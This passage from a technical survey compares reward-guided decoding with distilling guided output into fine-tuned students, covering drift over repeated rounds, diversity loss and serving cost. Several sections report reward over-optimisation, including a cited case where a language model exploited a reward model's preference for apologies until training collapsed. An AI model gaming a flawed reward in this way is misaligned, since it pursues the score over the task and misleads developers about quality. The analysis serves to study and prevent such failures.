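| Method | Training signal | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Reward of 1 for a correct path and −0.1 for a wrong one | $1/d$ or lower |
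| DPO | Pairs of correct and wrong paths | 0 on $G(5,5)$ and $G(3,8)$ |
| RPO | The same pairs | $1/d$ or lower |
| Q# and Controlled Decoding | A guide trained on the same paths, labelled 1 or 0 | Nearly perfect |

DPO collapsed because it lowered the probability of both paths in each pair. REINFORCE also fell to zero if the penalty for a wrong path was too large.

Guidance succeeded with a small change to the output distribution. On $G(5,5)$, the base model gives each of the five first steps a probability of about 20%. An exact guide at $\eta = 0.1$ would raise the correct step to 99.98%, a KL divergence of $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ from the base model. Q# had a larger KL divergence on GSM8K. So a small KL from the base model doesn't mean a change is easy to train into the weights.

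A shortage of correct samples can't explain the failures, because REINFORCE started from a model that found the right path at least a fifth of the time, and DPO and RPO had a correct path for every graph. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is hard for a transformer to unlearn. They also note that a belief state transformer, which learns to predict backwards as well as forwards, can solve the task during pre-training. This suggests that the training signal is the obstacle, although the belief state transformer also has a different architecture.

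### Would distillation fail as well?

Zhou and colleagues present the result as evidence for value-based methods over methods that update the model's weights. But they didn't train any of their baselines on the guided model's output, so the experiment doesn't show that distillation would fail.

It does give some reason to expect difficulty. Each graph has only one correct path, and a nearly perfect guided model would almost always write it. Fine-tuning on guided text would therefore be much like continuing pre-training on new graphs, and RPO's likelihood term already did something similar. Token-level targets would add little, because at the first step the guided distribution puts almost all its probability on the node that already comes next in the correct path.

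A shortcut left over from pre-training can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training was itself next-token training on correct paths, and it produced the shortcut. Starting again with a fresh student would not obviously help.

The guide may have succeeded because its training examples ranged from easy to hard. Suppose every prefix of a path had the same label as the full path, as in the mathematics experiments. To judge a finished path, the guide only has to compare the last node with the goal. One node earlier, it has to look one edge ahead, and it can build on this to judge earlier and earlier prefixes until it can judge the first step. A student trained on the same paths gets no such progression, since it can predict every token after the first step by following edges.

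If this explanation is right, a student might learn the task by predicting both the next token and the guide's value at each prefix. A developer could test this by training two copies of the pre-trained model on the same guided text and training only one of them to predict the values as well.

The star graph is an extreme case because Bachmann and Nagarajan designed it to expose a weakness of next-token prediction. On ordinary mathematics problems, methods that update the weights have produced large gains. For example, A*-PO added 13.4 points on MATH.

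### Coverage and the theory of sharpening

Huang and colleagues study a simpler target than a guided model, which lets them prove when fine-tuning will reach it. Their model scores its own responses by log-probability, $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, with no checker or reward model. They use the term "sharpening" for training the model towards high-scoring responses. The purpose of sharpening is to amortise selection by moving the computation it requires into training.

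The ideal output is the base model's most probable response, $y^*(x)$. If the student gives this response more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, will return it. This is because each token in the response must then have more than half of the probability at its own step.

Sampling can only reveal $y^*(x)$ if the base model writes it often enough. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient, an average over prompts:

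$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

Prompts with poor coverage dominate the average. If the best response has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 501. Fifty samples per prompt would include the best response on only about 5% of the poorly covered prompts.

The fine-tuning version is best-of-$N$ distillation on $n$ prompts, with log-probability as the reward and the likelihood loss for training. With $N = N^*\ln(2/\delta)$, the share of prompts on which the student gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, up to a constant, at most

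$$\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\rho)}{n} + \frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^*}.$$

$|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce, and $\rho$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The first term shrinks with more prompts and the second with more responses per prompt. The total number of samples needed to reduce the share of failures to $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $C_{\text{cov}}\ln|\Pi|/(\delta\epsilon^2)$.

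Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities. If the method uses the same number of responses for every prompt, the bound matches the fine-tuning guarantee up to logarithmic factors for a fixed $\delta$. Choosing that number adaptively reduces the dependence on $\epsilon$ from $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$.

These bounds cover only one possible cause of a shortfall, a shortage of good samples. They assume that the student can represent the best-of-N distribution exactly and that training finds the best-fitting student. The second assumption appears to fail for the star-graph models, which had the correct paths but didn't learn to plan.

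The first assumption can fail too. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training can't always build serial computation, such as a long chain of reasoning, into a network's weights. Best-of-N draws its responses in parallel, so this limit doesn't apply directly. Guidance falls in between because the guide evaluates candidates in parallel, but only after the base model has produced a shortlist at each token.

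### Reinforcement learning and exploration

Huang and colleagues also analyse a reinforcement-learning version, which maximises the same log-probability score minus a KL penalty weighted by $\eta$. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+1/\eta}$, so it concentrates on the most probable responses as $\eta$ shrinks.

When this version learns only from pairs of base-model responses, its guarantee still depends on coverage and also requires a margin between the best response and the runner-up. If the two have nearly equal probabilities, their rewards are nearly equal too, and training has to be very precise to separate them. Best-of-N selection picks the better one whenever both appear in the sample.

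Active exploration can remove the dependence on coverage. The student generates new responses during training, and a bonus in the loss encourages it to try informative ones. The number of samples then depends on how hard the set of possible models is to explore. Huang and colleagues give an example in which each response's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Fine-tuning on selected samples can take exponentially many samples in $d$, while exploration takes only polynomially many.

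Exploration is a possible advantage of training weights over guiding a frozen model. The Q# guarantee depends on how often the base model succeeds, because its labels come from base-model completions. But exploration helps only when the set of possible models has structure that lets the learner infer something about unseen responses. In the worst case, the guarantee for exploration is no better than one based on coverage, and Huang and colleagues show the exponential improvement only for their stylised example.

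### Sharpening in practice

Huang and colleagues first tested selection during inference on seven models and six tasks. Picking the most probable of up to 50 responses beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding in many cases but not all. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of responses $N$ grew, because the most probable responses were too short to contain proper reasoning.

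They then fine-tuned students on the selected responses for four combinations where selection had looked promising:

| Model | Task | Accuracy gain relative to greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | ProntoQA (logical reasoning) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

The student therefore gained at least some of the benefit of selection, although the figures come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so they are optimistic. Mistral's performance dropped sharply at first, and the model spent about 90% of its training steps recovering. Huang and colleagues suspect poorly tuned settings, so optimisation can go wrong even without a shortcut like the one in the star graph.

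### Measurements before and after distillation

Measuring directly what distillation loses requires comparing three systems: the base model, the same model with guidance, and a student model trained on the guided output. The tree search experiment by Feng and colleagues includes this comparison, as do two studies that use other forms of guidance.

In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to stop a 406-million-parameter model from adding false claims to news summaries. One method, ranking, generates ten summaries by beam search and picks the one that scores highest on automatic checks of faithfulness to the article. The other, lookahead, completes the summary from each candidate token and scores the completion, much as a guide would. They then trained a student of the same size on the resulting summaries and used greedy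 decoding to generate its output.

Potraghloo and colleagues used the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and renormalises. This is the optimum of the reinforcement-learning version of sharpening, with $\eta = 1/(\alpha-1)$. They sampled from this distribution with sequential Monte Carlo, using 16 candidates and $\alpha = 4$. During training, the student generates the candidates itself and learns from them, with each response weighted using a frozen copy of the original model.

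| Study, task and form of guidance | Measure | Base model | With guidance | Student | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, GSM8K, tree search | Accuracy | 41.4% | 51.9% | 47.9% | 62% |
| Feng and colleagues, alignment, tree search | Reward | 0.39 | 2.22 | 1.87 | 81% |
| Wan and colleagues, summaries, ranking | Factual error score (lower is better) | 65.4 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 73% |
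| Wan and colleagues, summaries, lookahead | Factual error score (lower is better) | 65.4 | 52.5 | 58.0 | 57% |
| Potraghloo and colleagues, MATH500, 16 candidates | Accuracy | 66.8% | 79.2% | about 78.5% | 94% |

The studies use different models and measures, so the differences between rows don't show which training method works best. In the summarisation study, some of the loss probably comes from the training mixture. Wan and colleagues gave equal weight to the guided summaries and the original human-written ones. They cite a finding that more than 70% of reference summaries contain unsupported claims, so the student was learning from both faithful and unfaithful examples.

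The 94% figure is the most encouraging, but accuracy differences in the main tests by Potraghloo and colleagues have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The student could therefore be as accurate as the sampler or a few points less accurate.

A student can have similar accuracy to the sampler without having a similar distribution. Potraghloo and colleagues estimated how strongly training had sharpened the student's token probabilities and got exponents between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on a setting in the loss. The sampler's target used an exponent of 4. In the accuracy tests, they also ran the student at a temperature of 1/4, which sharpens each token's distribution further.

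*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that a fine-tuned student can match a target distribution more closely than a decode-time sampler does. With 64 candidates and $\alpha = 4$, the sampler's effective number of candidates fell to about eight within 64 tokens of each reset, and only six distinct beginnings remained at the end. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to minimise the reverse KL to the power distribution directly. The model already samples at temperature $1/\alpha$, so the added weights only have to learn a correction for how likely the possible continuations are, which is the information a soft value contains.

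The resulting model was much closer to the target than the sampler was, but its accuracy gains were noisy, and it improved on plain low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already reasonably good at the task. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the sampler helps mostly by finding high-probability responses, whether or not it reproduces the power distribution. Matching the target more closely therefore doesn't necessarily make a student model more useful.

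### Unfamiliar prompts

No published work appears to compare a model whose guide reweights every token, as in Q# and MAVIS, with a student distilled from it, on either familiar or unfamiliar prompts. The closest evidence again comes from Potraghloo and colleagues. They trained mainly on GSM8K's grade-school questions, while the 94% figure is for the harder competition problems in MATH500. Mathematics training also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by up to 5.3 points. That gain is measured against the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the sampler's benefit on code the student kept.

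There is no general reason to expect either the guided model or the fine-tuned student to perform better on new prompts. The guide has to generalise its scores, while the student has to generalise the behaviour those scores produced. A sampler that uses only the base model's probabilities has no learned scores to generalise, so results from it may not apply to learned guides.

### Where a student could surpass its teacher

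No student can beat the exact optimum on the KL-penalised objective, but learned guides fall well short of that optimum, so a student could improve on the guided model it was trained on. Filtering out wrong answers can help, and so can averaging. If a guide's errors vary unpredictably between similar prefixes, a student trained on many responses can't reproduce them and will tend to learn the average preference, though it will still learn any consistent bias.

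A student can also look better than its teacher because of how it decodes. Suppose the guided model writes one correct response 60% of the time and various wrong ones otherwise. A student that copies this distribution exactly will always be right under greedy decoding. The guided model would be too, so a fair comparison must use the same decoding method for both. Potraghloo and colleagues report that their student, with one response per problem, scored 2.4 points higher on MATH500 than a published result that used 64 candidates. But their measurements of untrained models differ from published ones by up to 3 points, so this is weak evidence that the student is better.

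The clearest way for a student to outperform the original teacher is to apply guidance again to the student and distil the result. Wan and colleagues did this with ranking for five rounds. The student's factual error score fell from 58.8 to 54.0 in the second round, below the teacher's 56.3, and reached 45.9 in the fifth. But the same ranking method scored 51.5 in their main comparison of decoding methods, and the student's score did not fall below that until the third round.

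ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap with the human-written summaries, fell from 36.6 to 33.6 over the same rounds. Some of this decline may be harmless, because many of those summaries contain unsupported claims. But Wan and colleagues evaluated the students with the same kind of automatic faithfulness scores that the ranking step used. Human raters judged the decoding methods but not the repeatedly distilled students, so it isn't clear how much of the later improvement a reader would notice.

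## Stability over repeated rounds

Repeated distillation can produce a student that outperforms its first teacher, but drift can add up even when each round makes only a small change. The tilts that guidance applies to the output probabilities multiply when a student becomes the next base model or when each new guide builds on the last.

### How the tilts multiply

Suppose each round tilts the current model by the same reward, and the new student matches the tilted distribution exactly. Write $\pi_k$ for the student after $k$ rounds, with $\pi_0 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then

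$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\eta}.$$

After $k$ rounds, the student is the optimum of the original objective with $\eta/k$ in place of $\eta$, so the regularisation is $k$ times weaker. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result for a loop in which people pick their favourite of several outputs and the next model trains on the picks. As the number of candidates grows, $t$ rounds become equivalent to one round of KL-penalised training with regularisation strength $1/t$.

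Take $\eta = 1$, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a base model that is right 10% of the time:

| Rounds | Accuracy | KL from the base model | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 69% | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 2.30 | −1.30 |

If drift is measured from the base model, the first round scores best, and the second scores 0.04, below the base model's 0.10. Every round looks like an improvement if drift is measured from the previous student instead. With an exact checker, the developer may not mind, since 99.96% accuracy probably means $\eta$ was initially too high. The weaker penalty is dangerous when the reward is imperfect.

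### Errors in the reward multiply too

An error that adds the same amount to every response's reward is harmless, because renormalising removes it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-N, which depends only on how the reward ranks responses. Errors that differ between responses and persist across rounds cause the damage. If the reward overrates one response by $\epsilon$ relative to another, $k$ rounds multiply the odds in its favour by $e^{k\epsilon/\eta}$.

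Change the example so that 1% of the base model's responses are wrong but written in a style that earns a reward of 1.2:

| Rounds | Average reward | Correct | Wrong but overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 23% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 62% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 75% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.08 | 57% | 42% |
| 20 | 1.17 | 15% | 85% |

The average reward rises throughout, while accuracy peaks after five rounds and then collapses. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Testing the reward on the base model's output would have given little warning, because the reward's correlation with correctness is 0.93 on that output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a response with 2% probability has the highest reward and the lowest quality.

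Besides rising and then falling, accuracy can improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work on inference-time methods that found these three patterns, depending on how the errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

### Repeated best-of-N

Best-of-N reweights responses by the rank of their scores, and its effect compounds faster over repeated rounds. If a fraction $F$ of the base model's responses score no higher than a given response, then a fraction $F^N$ of the best-of-N responses do. After $k$ rounds the fraction is $F^{N^k}$, so $k$ rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round of best-of-$N^k$. The equivalent regularisation strength is $1/(N^k-1)$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

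The KL grows more slowly, by about $\ln N$ per round. With $N = 4$, it is 0.64 after one round, 3.2 after three and 12.9 after ten. In the first example, the KL cannot exceed 2.3, because once every response is correct, the checker gives them all the same score and further selection has no effect. With a reward model that seldom gives two responses the same score, selection can keep shifting toward rarer and rarer responses.

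The experiments by Sessa and colleagues are consistent with this. Reward levelled off with single-round distillation of best-of-N but kept rising with the repeated version, and both methods earned about the same reward at a given KL. J-BOND's KL rose roughly linearly during training. Sessa and colleagues warn that a very large $N$ eventually leads to over-optimisation and magnifies errors in the estimated ranks. For example, if a response beats 95% of the base model's responses but the estimate is 99%, best-of-8 gives it a third too much weight, while best-of-1,024 in a single step inflates its weight by a factor of about $10^{18}$. Small repeated steps avoid this problem by re-estimating ranks against the current anchor, but they can't correct a mistake in the reward itself.

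On Gemma 7B, an anchor that averaged the student's past weights gave the same reward as one replaced every 50 steps, with a much lower KL. Averaging doesn't limit how far the student can drift, though, because the anchor still moves with it.

### Anchoring to the original model

Limiting drift over repeated rounds requires keeping the original base model in the update. In the strictest version, every round tilts $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself, so the target stays the same and repetition only brings the student closer to it. Q# and MAVIS work this way, since each new guide tilts the frozen base model. A developer who fine-tunes can get the same effect by measuring the KL penalty from the original model instead of the latest student.

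A weaker version mixes some of the original model back in:

$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha}\;e^{r/\eta}.$$

Each round now discards a fraction $\alpha$ of the accumulated tilt before adding $1/\eta$, so the total levels off at $1/(\alpha\eta)$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the student's tilt never exceeds that of five plain rounds. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated best-of-N, which converges to an unregularised solution if it uses only the latest model and to a KL-regularised one if it mixes in the original model with suitable weights.

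Developers can also anchor the model by adding samples from the original model to each round's training data. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, show that without such samples the loop converges, but small errors in the reward can change what it converges to. For example, if the reward favours one of two equally good responses by only 0.01, that response eventually takes all the probability. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 460 rounds at $\eta = 1$ and five at $\eta = 0.01$.

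Zhao and colleagues prove that when people choose among $K$ candidates, the loop has a single, stable outcome if the original samples make up more than $1 - 1/K$ of the data, which is over half for two candidates and over three-quarters for four. Smaller shares may also work, but the proof doesn't cover them. Keeping original samples in the data also limits accuracy, because they include the original mistakes. In the example with 10% base accuracy, a training set that is half original samples cannot produce a student with more than 55% accuracy, and with many candidates per choice the loop settles at 34%.

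The reward's scale has to stay fixed as well. GRPO usually includes a KL penalty from the original model, but it also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what this does to the success rate $p_n$ after round $n$, if each round finds its exact optimum and GRPO's clipping is left out:

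$$p_n = \left[1 + \frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)\right]^{-1}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the regularisation strength and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, the success rate converges to a value above the base model's. With $\beta = 1$, a success rate that starts at 10% rises to 76%, falls to 53%, then settles at about 45%, compared with 23% for plain tilting. With $\beta = 0.5$, it passes 99.9% in the second round. As the success rate approaches 1, the standard deviation shrinks, which strengthens the tilt and pushes the rate still higher. The penalty for drifting from the base model applies in every round, but its weight relative to the reward keeps falling.

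### Over-optimisation in iterated training

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether each round should restart from the original model. They ran four rounds of PPO on a model with 410 million parameters. In each round, they trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on comparisons between the latest model's responses. A 7-billion-parameter reward model judged these comparisons in place of humans and also supplied the true score.

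Restarting from the original model and training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The true score at a given KL improved with each round, although the gains mostly levelled off after the third. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. New comparisons help because they come from the responses the model now writes, which is also why guided text helps a guide.

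Models that continued from the previous round's model started each round with all the KL they had already built up. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

The experiment used small models and a very weak KL penalty (0.0001), so a stronger penalty might have prevented much of the damage. The results are still consistent with the derivation. Restarting limits how far the tilts can accumulate but requires repeating some of the earlier training.

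Retraining the reward model may not be enough. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) argues that a harmful feedback loop can develop even when the reward model is updated every round, because each policy update does not account for its effect on later reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple case of exploitation within a single run. The reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, the language model produced more and more of them, and training collapsed.

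Freezing the language model doesn't remove this problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, DPO and selection at inference time. A guide trained on a reward model that favours apologies will favour them too. But a guide on a frozen base model applies the error once, at a strength set by $\eta$, while repeated fine-tuning can apply it again in every round.

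### Loss of diversity

Exact tilting keeps the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that their loop converges to the base model restricted to its highest-reward responses. If a student loses some of its correct methods, the cause must therefore be limited samples, imperfect training or a reward that scores correct answers differently. Limited sampling alone can cause this loss, because a small set of correct responses may include none that use a rare method.

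Language models can lose variety over repeated rounds even without a reward. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations. The last model used 24% fewer distinct words in a sample of 13,000. Yet collision entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses its words, rose by 0.91 bits because the most common words had become less dominant. A developer who tracked only that measure would have concluded that diversity was increasing.

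How much output diversity a reasoning model loses depends on the type of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared successive stages of several models' training. One model kept only 36% of its base model's diversity on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning, while a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base kept at least 71% on every task, with a median of 94%. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that the longer Gemma 2 2B trained on worked solutions, the more its answers to a problem converged on a single line of reasoning.

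By contrast, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent collapse in models trained by reinforcement learning. Models that became more accurate on a single attempt generally also became more likely to solve a problem within five or ten attempts. Ten attempts may be too few to reveal the loss of rare methods, but the finding is evidence against the idea that every kind of reward training narrows a model.

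Expert iteration repeats supervised fine-tuning, so the larger losses of diversity are the more relevant ones here. But they come from single stages of training and don't show how quickly diversity would fall over several rounds of distillation from a guide. The loss may be avoidable. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned several agents instead of one and reports that diversity held up over successive rounds while accuracy on MATH improved.

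### Instability during decoding

Guidance during decoding doesn't train a chain of students, but a badly chosen $\eta$ can still ruin the output. Zhou and colleagues varied $\eta$ on GSM8K validation problems and plotted accuracy against KL. Q# was more accurate than Controlled Decoding at the same KL. As guidance became stronger, Controlled Decoding's KL rose very steeply, and its accuracy eventually fell below the unguided base model's. Q# was much less sensitive to $\eta$.

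The two formulas suggest why. Suppose two tokens are equally good, but the guide estimates a 62% chance of success after one and 58% after the other. Controlled Decoding multiplies the odds in favour of the overrated token by $e^{0.04/\eta}$, which is 1.5 at $\eta = 0.1$, 7.4 at 0.02 and 55 at 0.01. Q# converts the estimates to soft values, which keeps the multiplier at about 1.07 (62/58) at all three settings.

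This protection is weaker on hard problems. If the true chance of success after a token is 0.01% and the guide estimates 1%, Q# at $\eta = 0.1$ gives the token about 69 times too much weight. Controlled Decoding gives it only 1.1 times too much, because the absolute error is tiny. The base model solves most GSM8K problems, so the GSM8K curves may make soft values look more robust than they would be on problems the base model rarely solves.

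Errors can also compound across the tokens of a response, just as they do across repeated rounds. If a guide wrongly raises the odds of one phrasing by 10% at each of 100 positions, a response that uses it every time becomes about 14,000 times more likely relative to one that never does. The effect is this large because the bias is consistent, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

A guide is less reliable on unfamiliar prefixes, which makes this worse. If guidance has a 0.5% chance per token of leading the model onto such a prefix, 78% of 300-token responses will reach one.

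### Detecting and reversing failures

Excessive drift is easiest to detect in a guided model. The server has both the base model's probabilities and the guided ones at every token, so it can sum their log-ratios as it generates a response and stop or regenerate one that has drifted too far. Checking a student requires an extra pass of the original model over the student's text. Training runs often include this pass, but a deployed student normally runs without the original model.

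A low KL does not guarantee that all is well, however. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO and tested early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions:

| Training step | KL | Reward used in training | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The logged KL is probably an average per token, since a KL of 0.007 for whole responses could change sampled accuracy by only about six points. Even measured over whole responses, a drop from 50% to 33% accuracy requires a KL of only 0.06. A model that can already write both good and bad answers needs only a small change in its output distribution to write more bad ones. By the end of training, 141 of 320 test questions had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

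The same would be true of a guided model, so both routes need a measure of quality that the guide or student was not trained on. Loss of diversity needs separate checks. *No Model Required* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for six generations and found that an entropy estimate computed from the text, without the model's probabilities, could detect the growing repetition. Srivastava recommends reporting several entropy measures alongside an independent quality measure.

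Once a developer has found the problem, a guided model is simpler to repair. Raising $\eta$ takes effect on the next request, and the base model's weights are intact. Restoring a fine-tuned student from a saved checkpoint is just as reliable if the checkpoint predates the failure, but it discards the later rounds and any training data the damaged student generated. Continuing to train the damaged student is riskier, since in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues even better reward models did not restore the worst over-optimised models.

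## Serving cost and when distillation pays for itself

A guided model is easier to fix than a distilled student, but the server has to run the guide for every response. The cheaper option depends on how many tokens the system will serve and how the guide scores its candidates.

### Arithmetic per token

Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Generating a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOP per token. A base model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion FLOP, or 16 GFLOP. This count leaves out attention to earlier text, which for Llama 3 8B adds about 3% with 1,000 tokens of context and about 50% with 16,000.

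A guide with $G$ parameters that scores $k$ candidates separately adds $k$ evaluations, so the total per token is

$$C_{\text{guided}} = 2N + 2kG.$$

Scoring 15 candidates with a 1-billion-parameter guide adds 30 GFLOP, nearly twice the base model's own computation. A guide that outputs values for the whole vocabulary at once adds only $2G$, or 2 GFLOP. Q# uses a single forward pass to avoid processing the prefix 20 times, but its guide still does separate computation for each of the 20 candidates, about 40 GFLOP in total.

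A FLOP comparison for MAVIS therefore depends on how the guide evaluates the 15 candidates. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and a 1-billion-parameter guide, the base model alone uses 14 GFLOP per token. If the guide runs once on the prefix and returns all 15 values, the total is 16 GFLOP. If it runs separately on each candidate, the total is 44 GFLOP, about three times the base model's compute. A developer could use the same compute to sample three unguided responses and keep the best one, so best-of-3 would then be the fair baseline.

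In the Q# ablation, separate scoring therefore raised accuracy by one point but required 20 times as much guide arithmetic. A larger whole-vocabulary guide might achieve the same gain with less arithmetic, since one with 3 billion parameters would need 6 GFLOP per token instead of 40.

### Why latency differs from arithmetic cost

The time to produce a token often depends more on reading memory than on arithmetic. For each token, the GPU reads all of the model's weights from memory, which is 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. On a GPU that reads 3 TB per second and sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second, reading the base model's weights takes 5.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.04 milliseconds. Reading the guide's weights takes another 0.7 milliseconds, and the GPU can score all 15 candidates during that time. For a single user, guidance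 adds about 12% to the response time, and the number of candidates has little effect on it.

Busy servers work differently. They process many requests as a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them, and arithmetic becomes the limit. The same assumptions give these times for each step, in which every request in the batch gains one token:

| Requests in the batch | Base model alone | With 15 candidates scored separately | With a whole-vocabulary guide |
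|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 ms | 6.0 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 16 | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 128 | 5.3 ms | 14.9 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 512 | 20.5 ms | 58.9 ms | 23.0 ms |

A developer who tests a guide on one request at a time could therefore measure a small overhead and later find that the busy service takes almost three times as long per token.

The guide also needs its own cache. Servers store intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. The cache takes about 128 KB per token for Llama 3 8B and about 32 KB for a Llama guide with 1 billion parameters. The extra memory reduces the number of requests that fit in a batch.

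Finally, a guide that scores a shortlist adds delay because it can't run at the same time as the base model. It can't start until the base model has produced the shortlist, and the base model can't start the next token until the server has used the guide's scores to choose the current one. A whole-vocabulary guide needs only the prefix, so it can run alongside the base model on a second GPU and may add very little delay.

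### Measured savings from whole-vocabulary scoring

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurements in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Their guide, FaRMA, has the architecture of an ordinary language model but outputs a value for every possible next token instead of a probability. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with a base model and guides of about 1 billion parameters each. One baseline, Controlled Decoding, scored ten candidates per token. Another, CARDS, calls its reward model less often but makes the base model generate more text.

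| Method | Base-model calls per summary | Guide or reward-model calls per summary | Time for 100 summaries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 2 min | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 min | 1.15 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 min | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 min | 2.05 |
| DPO | – | – | 2 min | 2.08 |
| PPO | – | – | 2 min | 2.05 |

Controlled Decoding should require 11 times as much computation as the base model, and FaRMA twice as much. In measurements, they took about 15 and 2.5 times as long, respectively. Subtracting the base model's time leaves roughly 30 milliseconds per guide call, whether the call scored one candidate or the whole vocabulary. Controlled Decoding's ten calls per token therefore probably ran one after another, and a server that batched them would narrow the gap at low traffic.

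The rewards have standard errors of 0.14 to 0.18, so FaRMA, DPO and PPO are indistinguishable on quality, while FaRMA is clearly better than Controlled Decoding. This doesn't contradict the Q# ablation, because FaRMA also has a different training target. It sets a prefix's value to that of its best next token, whereas Controlled Decoding uses ordinary values.

A smaller guide was faster but improved the reward less. On a dialogue task, a 2.8-billion-parameter base model alone took 2 minutes to generate 50 responses and reached a reward of 1.18. Adding a guide of the same size raised the time to 5 minutes and the reward to 1.80, while a guide half that size took 3 minutes and reached 1.41.

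Rashid and colleagues describe fine-tuning as more expensive to train, but in their experiments, training the guide (FaRMA) took more GPU time than fine-tuning with DPO. For summarisation, FaRMA trained for 70 minutes on four GPUs, or 4.7 GPU-hours, and DPO for 150 minutes on one GPU of the same type, or 2.5 GPU-hours. For dialogue, FaRMA took 7.3 GPU-hours and DPO took 2.5. DPO trained only a small set of added weights, which probably explains much of the difference. The DPO model was also faster to serve and about as good, so for one fixed objective, fine-tuning used less total GPU time from the first response onward.

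### Guiding only some tokens

Another way to save work is to run the guide only where the choice of token is likely to matter. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, decide this from the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution,

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

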